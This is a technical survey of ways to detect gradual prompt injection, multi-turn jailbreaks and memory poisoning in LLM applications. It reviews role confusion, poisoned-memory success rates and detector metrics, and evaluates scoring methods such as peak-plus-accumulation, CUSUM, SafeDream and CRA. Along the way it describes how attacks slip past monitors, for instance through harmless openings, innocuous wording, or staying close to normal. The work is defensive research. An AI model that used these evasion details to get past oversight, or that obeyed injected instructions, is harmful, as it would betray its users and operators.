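# Detecting gradual instruction injection and persistent malicious state in LLM applications: monitoring approaches and their limits

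## How instructions build up and persist in LLM applications

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application is the software around the model, such as a chat assistant, a customer-service bot, or a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. This software passes the model a lot of text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend, whether someone types it directly or hides it in a web page, email or file that the model reads.

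The simplest defence is a filter that inspects each message separately. An attacker can evade it through gradual injection, which spreads an injection over several turns or sessions so that each part looks harmless alone. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, after which the application clears the model's working context. An attacker can also create persistent malicious state by getting content into an assistant's memory, summaries, files or saved skills, where it remains after the turn in which it entered. To detect either, a monitor has to look at more than the current message.

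### What the model receives at each step

The model itself stores nothing between calls. For each output, the application assembles a block of text, called the context, and sends all of it to the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the usual contents as system instructions, tools, external data and the message history.

Suppose a user asks a travel-booking assistant for a hotel in Lisbon. At the first step, the context holds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a few memories about the user, and the request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request for the application to run a search. The application runs the search and appends the result, so at the second step the context also holds descriptions written by the hotels. By the third step, it may also hold guest reviews, which anybody could have written. An agent is a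 model that repeats this loop without waiting for the user, and its input grows with every pass. A sentence from a review added at step three will still be in the context at step thirty unless something removes it.

LLM applications usually have to condense long contexts, because contexts have a size limit and models recall information less accurately as the context fills. Anthropic describes a common method called compaction, in which the application has the model summarise the conversation and starts a new context from the summary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Agents also write notes to files outside the context and read them back later. Both practices let content persist after the original text is gone, and can lose the record of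 where it came from. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study mostly by researchers at Huawei Canada, observe that compaction prompts typically do not require the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. A claim from a stranger's web page can therefore appear in the agent's summary with no sign of its source.

### Why instructions and data have no firm boundary

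A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command can end up executing that text, an attack known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries largely solved this problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that comparing the two attacks misleads engineers because LLMs have no equivalent cure. He gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The instruction and the CV reach the model as one run of text, and the model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from that text.

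Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that label it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of roles follows these tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since only the tags varied, the classifiers could learn only how tags affect those activations. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The classifiers gave passages of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with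 the entire conversation wrapped in user tags.

So the style of a passage, which an attacker controls, determined its role in the model's internal representation, and the tag had little effect. Beyond the single gardening chat, Ye and colleagues also measured this confusion in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

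Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each equally likely. The observer's smallest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error. For single tokens overlap is certain, because the word "should" maps to the same vector in a system prompt and in a web page. For the deeper layers, where a representation also reflects the surrounding text, the three independent researchers assume overlap and do not derive it, and that is the weakest joint of the proof. From this and two further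 steps they conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a shared pipeline can guarantee that untrusted text never steers a privileged decision through the way it is encoded.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often a good defence fails. It also does not apply to designs that enforce separation by construction, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that cannot flow from one to the other, or a policy engine outside the model that decides which tool calls may run. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes the delimiters, role labels and warnings now in use as useful, but states that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

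Prompt injection attacks have become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. OpenAI argues that a filter that reads one input would have to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. The company has some interest in this conclusion because it sells agents that also rely on other controls, but the reasoning holds up, since whether a request is legitimate often depends on what the user asked for several turns earlier.

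### Jailbreaks, injected content and stored state

Work on attacks that unfold over time runs together several situations that call for different detectors.

In a gradual jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who works over many turns to get output that the operator's rules forbid, perhaps by asking for harmless-looking fragments or by pressing the model until it stops refusing. The evidence is in the user's messages and the model's replies.

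When an attacker injects instructions gradually through content, the user is typically the victim. The attacker writes the documents, emails or tool results that the agent reads, and may never interact with the agent directly. A monitor that tracks the user's intentions from turn to turn will find nothing wrong, because those intentions are harmless. The evidence is in the retrieved text and in any mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent does.

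Stored malicious state differs from gradual injection and jailbreaks in how long it lasts, regardless of who wrote it. In the session where a stored entry does harm, the user may be honest and the documents clean, and the only malicious text may be one sentence that the application itself supplied from memory. These categories can overlap, since a gradual injection or a jailbreak can end in a stored entry.

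Much of the test data for gradual attacks covers only jailbreaks. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) presents one of the more careful sets, with 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each, half of them attacks and half harmless counterparts on the same topics. The paper's taxonomy includes context poisoning, in which adversarial content enters the history and biases later replies, but the released attacks are all user-led (fragmented requests, pressure on refusals, piecemeal collection of personal facts). A later 2,000-session version adds persona play and padding with irrelevant text, while context poisoning is left for a future release.

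Benchmarks for injection detectors often don't test attacks that build up over time. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) evaluates seven detectors on single English inputs, and none of the detectors keeps a record of earlier requests. Collections of agent runs include injections through tool results, but each run generally covers only one session. A headline figure for multi-turn attack detection therefore most likely reflects attacks by persistent users, and it may not carry over to poisoned documents or memories.

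### The memory cycle

Dash and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, the context of the current session, from long-term memory, a store the agent consults across sessions. The agent writes information to long-term memory, retrieves it and uses it in a cycle.

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives a harmless example. A user asking about restaurants mentions being vegetarian, and the application saves that fact to its memory store. Weeks later, the user opens a new session and asks for help with meal preparation without mentioning diet. The application retrieves the entry because it relates to food and adds it to the context, so the model suggests lentils instead of chicken.

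Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, set the cycle out in two lines. Let M be the memory store, U the input in the first session and U′ the input in a later one. W is the mechanism that writes memories, R the one that retrieves them, and G the model that generates the response y:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the example, U is the restaurant conversation, W(U, M) is the entry about diet, and U′ is the request for meals. U does not appear in the second line, so when the model acts, the only information it has from that conversation is what W saved.

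In some LLM products, the model calls a memory tool during the conversation, while in others a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to save. ChatGPT has moved toward saving memories in the background. Its first memory feature, from 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn memories from past chats, and the 2026 system synthesises them from many conversations. Users can review a summary of the result. This makes monitoring harder, because a memory no longer has to correspond to one visible event in one conversation. Dash and colleagues count four channels through which agents write long-term memory, ranging from following direct instructions to converting finished tasks into reusable skills.

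Suppose the input U includes an attacker's document, and W stores a fabricated preference. This kind of memory poisoning, which security researchers have also documented in commercial products, has to succeed at all three stages. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the writing stage on 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. The success rate reached 99.8% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 entries on the 200 goals that concerned agent actions. When all the stages were chained and a separate program managed memory, the behaviour the attacker wanted appeared in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational tests, depending on the model.

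An ordinary injection works only when it is present in the context, but Dash and colleagues point out that a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, after which the agent treats the entry as its own trusted knowledge. They find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, the record of where a stored entry came from and what it passed through. Without that record, an entry such as "The user is vegetarian" looks the same whether it came from the user or a web page.

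### Risk that only the history reveals

Mishra and colleagues give a formal condition for sessions that defeat a turn-by-turn filter. Write the session as turns t₁ to tₙ. Let g(tᵢ) be a risk score between 0 and 1 that a detector computes from turn i alone, with alarm threshold τ. Let G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) be a score that also takes in everything before turn i, with its own threshold θ. The session belongs to the class when

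- the session as a whole violates the policy in force;
- the highest single-turn score stays below its threshold: max g(tᵢ) < τ;
- the highest history score reaches its own: max G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ.

In a hypothetical eight-turn conversation, each turn scores between 0.1 and 0.3, so a filter with a per-turn threshold of 0.5 passes them all. By turn six, the score for the accumulated conversation reaches 0.7, which exceeds the session threshold of 0.6 and triggers an alarm.

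Which sessions belong to this class depends on the filter g, since a better filter would detect some of them from a single turn. The third line is a weak condition, because a function that gave every conversation the maximum score would satisfy it for every attack while also raising an alarm on every harmless chat. A history score is useful only if it rarely crosses θ in ordinary sessions, so the false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. The definition also needs to be extended to cover stored state, because the part of the history that reveals the attack may be in a session that ended a month earlier.

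### Measuring a detector

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. All three depend on the alarm threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a detector without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because it measures only ranking, it can be badly misleading. One stripped-down variant of the detector that Mishra and colleagues trained reached an AUROC of 1.000 on 240 synthetic test sessions, yet it flagged every harmless session at the threshold they had fixed beforehand. They also show that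 counting turns scores 1.0 on CoSafe, an older set of 1,800 conversations in which the task is to tell gradual attacks from direct ones, because every gradual attack has three user turns and every direct attack has one.

How early the alarm comes also matters for attacks that unfold over time. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) defines time to detection as the first turn at which the risk score passes the threshold, or infinity if it never does, so lower is better. Mishra and colleagues use the same name for the number of turns remaining when the alarm sounds, so higher is better and the two papers' figures cannot be compared directly. Data sets also differ in whether they label a conversation as an attack whenever the user attempted a jailbreak or only if the model gave in. Under the second definition, an alert on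 a failed attempt counts as a false positive.

Attacks are also rare. Suppose an application handles 10,000 sessions, 10 of which are attacks, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The detector catches nine of the ten attacks and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. An analyst who opens an alert will find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve. The general formula, with π for the share of sessions that are attacks, is

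precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

For even half the alerts to be genuine at this attack rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly eleven times lower.

Attacks are usually far more common in published tests than in deployment. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They then trained a simple detector on records of agents' tool calls and tested it on 1,656 synthetic sessions, about half of them attacks. It had an AUROC of 0.879, with 77% recall and a 19% false positive rate. On an evenly split test set, these rates give a precision of 80%. Precision falls to 7.6% when 2% of sessions are attacks, or about twelve false alerts for every true one,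 and to 0.4% when one session in a thousand is an attack. Shire and Kim report a similar drop for single inputs, from a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack to 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on the harmless traffic it sees. Abbasi and colleagues found that precision at the 2% attack rate was 11.7% against plainly harmless sessions and 3.9% against harmless sessions chosen to resemble attacks. In Shire and Kim's tests, a detector with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98 on familiar data still misclassified about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Those prompts were a stress test, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but a company whose customers are programmers or security staff has reason to worry about false positives.

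Long conversations make false alarms even more likely, because a detector that scores every turn and alerts at the first score over its threshold can err on any message. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and these errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless twenty-turn sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰). Errors within one conversation tend to cluster, so the true figure is usually lower. Even so, a 1% false positive rate per input (the unit Shire and Kim use) is a far weaker result than 1% per session (the unit in Abbasi and colleagues' tests).

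## Adding up suspicion from turn to turn

The simplest detectors that look at a whole session give each turn a risk score, combine the scores into one number, and raise an alarm when that number reaches a threshold. Combining the scores takes microseconds, which suits a proxy, a program that inspects every request between an application and the model provider. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, notes that having a second LLM judge each request would add 100 to 500 milliseconds, cost money, and give attackers another model to target with prompt injection.

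### Why an average fails

One obvious way to combine the scores is a weighted average in which later turns count for more. Corll examines a version that gives the first turn a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 2:

session score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If every turn has the same score s, the weighted average is also s. A session whose turns all score 0.5 therefore scores 0.5, whether it has three turns or thirty, and never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Five of nine attacks that Corll wrote by hand matched suspicious patterns on every user turn but still averaged between 0.3 and 0.5.

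A weighted average of per-turn scores cannot exceed the highest score. Mishra and colleagues define a class of sessions in which every turn scores below the per-turn threshold, so an average held to the same threshold misses all of them. A lower session threshold would catch some, but three turns at 0.5 would still have the same average as thirty.

Corll overstates the problem in one place, writing that a persistent attack scores the same as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation. Three clean turns followed by one at 0.5 give a weighted average of about 0.17, while an attack that scores 0.5 on every turn averages 0.5. The average reflects the share of suspicious turns but not their number.

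### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's replacement starts from the most suspicious turn and adds to it. The detector first checks each user message or tool result against regular expressions, patterns that match particular phrasings. The patterns belong to categories with fixed weights: 0.5 for attempts to give the model a new role, 0.4 for planting instructions to use later, and 0.3 each for claims of borrowed authority and for probing the model's limits. A fifth category, repetition, has a weight of 0.2 and relies on a similarity calculation instead of phrases. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The session score is

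score = peak + ρ × match ratio + δ × (categories − 1) + escalation bonus + repetition bonus

again up to a maximum of 1, and the proxy blocks the request at 0.7 or above. The terms are:

- **Peak:** the highest score of any turn.
- **Match ratio:** the share of turns that match at least one pattern. The persistence factor ρ is 0.45 by default.
- **Categories:** the number of different categories matched across the session. Each one after the first adds δ = 0.15, and the term is zero if there are none.
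- **Escalation bonus:** 0.2 if scores rise at every step over the last three or more turns.
- **Repetition bonus:** 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are near-copies, meaning that more than half of the distinct three-word sequences in the pair occur in both messages.

If four turns all match the role category and nothing else, the peak is 0.5 and the match ratio is 1.0. The score is then 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.45 = 0.95, so the proxy blocks the request. The weighted average would have been 0.5. If only the last of four turns matches, in a category with weight 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.41 and the request passes.

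Despite the name "accumulation", the formula doesn't add up suspicion as matching turns accumulate. The match ratio is a proportion, so four matching turns out of four and twenty out of twenty both score 0.95. The formula gives a high proportion of matches a higher score than an average would, but it also ignores the length of the session. Each harmless turn lowers the ratio, so a session's score can fall as the conversation continues. Corll calls the repetition bonus "near-threshold", but it equals the threshold and so blocks a session without any other evidence. An honest user who resubmits a long prompt four times with small edits could trigger it.

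### What Corll's test measured

Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It flagged 534 of the attacks (90.8% recall) and 121 of the harmless conversations (a 1.20% false positive rate). Precision was 81.5% on this test set, where 5.5% of conversations were attacks. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 7% if one conversation in a thousand were an attack.

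The test uses a fairly good set of harmless conversations. Ten thousand come from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT sessions, and the false alarms arose from things real users do, such as role play, fiction with authority figures, and discussion of what AI can do. However, Corll kept only conversations with no toxic turns, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

The attack data is much weaker. Apart from the nine handwritten cases, Corll built the attacks from 82,000 adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak attempts. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences from these "across four L4 categories" and combined them into 579 conversations. L4 is Corll's name for the multi-turn scoring layer under test, so the detector's own categories determined which sentences entered the test. The paper does not specify whether the extraction used the detector's regular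 expressions. If it did, every extracted sentence matched by construction, and the 90.8% mostly measures the arithmetic that combines the scores. Either way, the 579 conversations contain only kinds of attack that the detector has a category for.

Another experiment in the paper shows that recall depends closely on how Corll built the attacks. Raising ρ from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. A session that matches one category of weight 0.3 on every turn scores 0.675 at the lower setting and exactly 0.700 at the higher one, so a batch of assembled conversations crossed the threshold together. Real attacks would be unlikely to share a score like this. Corll also chose the default ρ of 0.45 using the same conversations that produced the headline figures, with no separate test set.

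Of the 54 missed attacks, 15 opened with harmless turns that lowered the match ratio. The other 39 used only categories with a weight of 0.3. Corll's account doesn't fully explain why these 39 were missed, because it gives them a score of 0.75, which is above the threshold. Presumably some of their turns matched no pattern.

Corll also ran the detector on two outside collections: SafeMTData, where the attacker moves gradually toward a harmful topic, and a set of social-engineering conversations from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data. Neither the detector nor the weighted average caught anything in either collection. Their innocuous language matches none of the patterns, so every turn scores zero and there is nothing to add up. Corll reports this openly, treats such attacks as out of scope, and leaves them out of the 90.8%. An operator who reads only that figure could easily miss the exclusion. The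 formula ships in Parapet, a free open-source firewall whose product page, *Open-source LLM security*, advertises the 90.8% and 1.20% without mentioning the results on these two collections.

### Cumulative sums

Statisticians have studied how to accumulate weak evidence since long before LLMs. Early factory control charts compared each measurement with fixed limits and ignored the earlier ones, which made them slow to reveal small faults. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the alternative that E. S. Page proposed in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. In the form used for conversations, it keeps one running total G:

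G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ), with G₀ = 0

Here Λ_t is the evidence from turn t, and κ is its usual value in harmless conversations. Each turn changes the total G by Λ_t − κ, but G cannot fall below zero. The detector raises an alarm when G reaches a set level A.

The evidence is often the log-odds of a risk score r, log(r / (1 − r)), which is zero at r = 0.5 and negative below it. Here is an invented run with κ = −2 and an alarm level of A = 3.

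| Turn | Risk score r | Λ (log-odds) | Λ − κ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1.4 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.075 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1.1 | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.29 | −0.9 | +1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.31 | −0.8 | +1.2 | 3.3 (alarm) |

No turn scores above 0.31, so a per-turn filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of them. The odd result at turn 2 almost disappears from the running total after one ordinary turn, but the three raised scores in a row from turn 4 onward add up and trigger the alarm.

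The floor at zero keeps a long harmless opening from offsetting later suspicion. Without it, fifty quiet turns could push the total far below zero, and an attack starting at turn 51 would first have to bring it back up. Corll's match ratio has a similar weakness, which is why it missed some attacks that followed harmless openings. CUSUM also responds to length, since twenty mildly suspicious turns raise the total more than four do.

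That sensitivity can cause false alarms. If a harmless user's subject keeps the scores slightly above κ, as computer security might, the total will climb until the alarm goes off. The total also starts at zero in each session, so if a memory was poisoned last month, any suspicion raised then is not carried over.

### What the optimality theorem covers

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any rule that raises a false alarm no more often than once every γ observations on average. Gary Lorden posed the problem of finding such a rule in 1971, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM solves it exactly.

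The assumptions Veeravalli and Banerjee set out are that the observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and a different known distribution after it, and that only the time of the change is unknown. The amount added at each step must also be the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is under the second distribution than under the first.

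When false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay is roughly

delay ≈ log γ / D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly the second distribution differs from the first. With D = 1, for example, one false alarm per thousand turns costs a delay of about seven turns, and one per million costs about fourteen. That is an excellent bargain on a production line, but many jailbreaks are over in five turns.

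Conversations do not satisfy these assumptions, because a user's next message depends on the model's last reply, and an attack may intensify instead of settling into a second fixed pattern. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change detection for deployed LLMs but argues that the relevant change is in how each score depends on everything before it, and that the behaviour may keep shifting afterwards. Dependence between turns does not by itself rule out change detection. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that an extended CUSUM remains optimal for some dependent data, though only in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare.

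An attacker who reacts to the detector is a more serious problem, but the theorem covers part of it. *Sequential Change Detection Revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) shows that Lorden's worst case includes a change whose timing depends on everything observed so far. The guarantee therefore holds even if an attacker watches the session and starts at the worst possible moment. It no longer applies if the attacker also chooses what the detector observes after the start, because the theorem assumes that the distribution of those observations is fixed in advance.

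Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse an opponent who knows γ and uses it to decide how close to normal to stay. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. Catching an attack then takes time of the same order as the time between false alarms, which makes the detector of little use. In their model, staying close to normal also limits the harm the opponent can do at each step. Their results are for independent numerical observations and can't be used to predict the delay for a chatbot, but they remove any basis for calling CUSUM optimal against an adaptive attacker.

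Updating κ as a user's habits change would spare the security specialist, but it could also let a slow attack go unnoticed. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared fixed and moving baselines in simulated groups of AI agents. Monitors with a fixed baseline flagged agents that were legitimately learning, while those with a moving baseline missed agents that turned hostile slowly enough. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that every monitor faces this trade-off.

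### CUSUM in SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to jailbreak detection. Its detector computes a risk score from the internal activations of the model under attack, Qwen2.5-7B, so it does not depend on suspicious phrases. It converts each turn's score to log-odds and adds these up with the formula above. When the total is high but below the alarm level, a small network simulates three further turns, eight times with user messages typical of attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the attack versions end with much higher totals than the harmless ones, the detector raises the alarm early.

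The researchers used three public sets of multi-turn jailbreaks: XGuard-Train with about 30,000 conversations, SafeDialBench with 4,000, and SafeMTData with 1,700. For each attack, they had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic and of similar length, so that attacks could not be identified by topic alone. They measured timing as lead, the number of turns from the alarm to the first harmful reply, which is positive when the alarm came first. A reply counted as harmful when at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

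| Test set | Recall | False positive rate | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

Five existing classifiers that judge each turn separately had recall of 52% to 73% on XGuard-Train, with false positive rates of 15% to 22%, and on average they reacted after the harmful reply. The comparison favours SafeDream because it trained on other conversations from the same datasets, while the classifiers ran with their default settings. TARS, which retrains the model itself to refuse, came closer to SafeDream's results, with 85.4% recall and a false positive rate of 5.9%, and reacted an average of 0.38 turns before the harmful reply.

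SafeDream's lead depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. If a flag from any one of the three classifiers is enough, its average lead on XGuard-Train falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53, so the alarm comes about a turn and a half after the first harmful reply. If all three must agree, the lead rises to 1.54 turns. SafeDream was ahead of the strongest alternatives under every definition, so its ranking looks reliable, but on average it warns before the harm only under the two definitions that count fewer replies as harmful.

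Removing CUSUM from the detector raised recall on XGuard-Train from 88.7% to 93.8% and lead from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but it also raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. CUSUM therefore made this detector slower and slightly less sensitive in exchange for far fewer false alarms, which is a sensible trade for anything that interrupts users. The ability to recognise attacks came from the per-turn score. Results on SafeMTData support this, because Corll's phrase patterns caught nothing there, and SafeDream's advantage began with a score above zero.

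Each "per-turn" score also reflects the earlier turns, however, because Qwen reads the whole conversation up to the current message before the detector takes its activations. CUSUM then counts some of that evidence again. Yan and colleagues cite the optimality theorem to support their choice, but the theorem assumes independent observations from two known distributions. Their scores are not independent and come from a trained classifier, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

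Those experiments leave it unclear how much turn order contributes to detection. A network given each turn's features separately distinguished attacks from harmless conversations barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.517. Yet a stripped-down SafeDream, which the paper also describes as single-turn classification, still had 83.0% recall with 9.8% false positives. These results are hard to reconcile because both used the same features. The detector already raises a false alarm in about one harmless conversation in thirteen, and the rate may be higher with real users, since GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations. All the attacks come from hostile users, so the experiments don't cover poisoned documents or tool results. The detector also needs access to the model's activations. Yan and colleagues tested it on only one model and caution that unfamiliar kinds of attack may require retraining.

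## Tracking where a whole conversation is heading

Detectors that match phrases miss attacks written in innocuous language, so other detectors use the meaning of the session. They track how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, what the model has disclosed, or what an agent has done with its tools. The simplest approach is to give the whole transcript to a language model and ask whether it shows an attack.

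### Drift, disclosure and weakening refusals

Mishra and colleagues call their detector the Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) framework. It updates three signals after every turn.

The first, semantic drift, compares the conversation with its opening. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With e₀ for the user's opening intent and eₜ for a summary of the conversation at turn t,

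S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The second signal tracks what the model has revealed. A program picks out people, organisations and places in the replies and records which attributes of each the model has disclosed, such as an employer or a schedule. Each attribute adds a weight, from 0.05 for a public fact to 0.35 for a restricted one. If wₖ is the weight disclosed so far about entity k, and aₖ is the share of its attributes disclosed, then

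S₂ = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ

where wₖᵐᵃˣ is the weight of everything there is to disclose about that entity. Because of the squaring, one nearly complete profile counts for much more than the same number of facts scattered over many people.

The third signal, S₃, measures whether refusals are becoming rarer. It is the slope of refusals over the last six turns with the sign reversed, so it is positive when refusals are declining. The reference version detects refusals using a list of keywords.

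The framework then combines the three:

CRA = 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

The function σ maps the refusal signal to a value between 0 and 1, and κ sets how sharply σ responds to changes in the signal. A hypothetical session with S₁ = 0.8, S₂ = 0.3 and σ(κS₃) = 0.7 would score 0.14 + 0.135 + 0.14 = 0.415, which is below the suggested warning level of 0.45, so it would not trigger a warning.

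The researchers set these weights by hand, and the combined score was barely better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.598 on their original benchmark, 0.569 after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the benchmark's templates, and 0.523 once they added persona play and padding. At the threshold that gave 90% recall on the original set, it flagged two thirds of the harmless sessions.

Those averages combine very different results for different attack types. On the original benchmark, the score ranked fragmented requests (0.985) and pressure on refusals (1.000) almost perfectly, but it scored 0.159 on piecemeal collection of personal facts, far worse than chance. The harmless sessions in that group discuss people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, whom the name recogniser finds easily, while the attacks concern invented people, whom it often misses. The disclosure signal therefore partly measured how famous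 the people were. A search for better weights raised the figure on all five attack types from 0.523 to 0.784, but only by putting 95% of the weight on refusals and none on drift.

### When the number of turns gives the answer away

The same hand-weighted score reached an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe, where turn counts alone separate gradual attacks from direct ones. The direct attacks last one turn, so they cannot drift. GPT-4o-mini, judging the full CoSafe transcripts, scored only 0.659, probably because both groups could reasonably be judged dangerous.

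Mishra and colleagues then replaced the one-turn cases with 132 harmless three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The hand-weighted score fell to 0.083. Ordinary users changed the subject more than attackers did, so the drift signal ranked them as more suspicious. The threshold tuned on CoSafe flagged all 120 harmless chats it was applied to.

A detector can still pick up on a conversation's length when the turn count is left out of its inputs. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 automated jailbreak attempts that escalate step by step, and trained classifiers to distinguish successes from failures by each conversation's path through embedding space. The AUROC was 0.991, but failures always ran to the eight-turn limit, whereas successes took 3.3 turns on average. Removing the turn count left the AUROC at 0.991 because the length of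 the path carried the same information. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 only when the researchers used just the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that had lasted at least that long.

That remainder may be a real signal, and it was still at 0.61 after two turns. But it predicts which attacks will work, and because the data include no harmless conversations, we can't tell from it whether the shape of a conversation separates attackers from ordinary users. An AUROC for session-level detection means little unless attack and harmless sessions have the same lengths, so Mishra and colleagues fixed every session in their own benchmark at eight user turns.

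### A learned score and an awkward comparison

Mishra and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, CRA-Net, to replace the fixed weights. It has about 52,000 parameters and takes eight numbers per turn: the three signals, the reply's length, the turn's position, the count of newly mentioned entities, a refusal probability and the score of any existing filter. Training penalises it for encoding the number of turns. CRA-Net scored 0.993 on the original benchmark but 0.829 on the paraphrased one, so part of its original score came from memorising templates. A variant also penalised for encoding the type of attack scored 0.919 on both.

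Neither version detects attacks well if they are of a type it wasn't trained on. When trained on four types and tested on the fifth, CRA-Net averaged 0.628 and the variant 0.647, and both scored below 0.5 on fragmented requests. The researchers therefore don't present CRA-Net as a general guardrail.

They tested it on 750 gradual, human-written attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless ShareGPT chats, all with three user turns. For comparison, they also ran Meta's Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion), two guard models, which are language models trained to label conversations safe or unsafe.

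| Detector | AUROC on human-written attacks |
|---|---|
| Hand-weighted score | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, type-penalised variant | 0.929 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |

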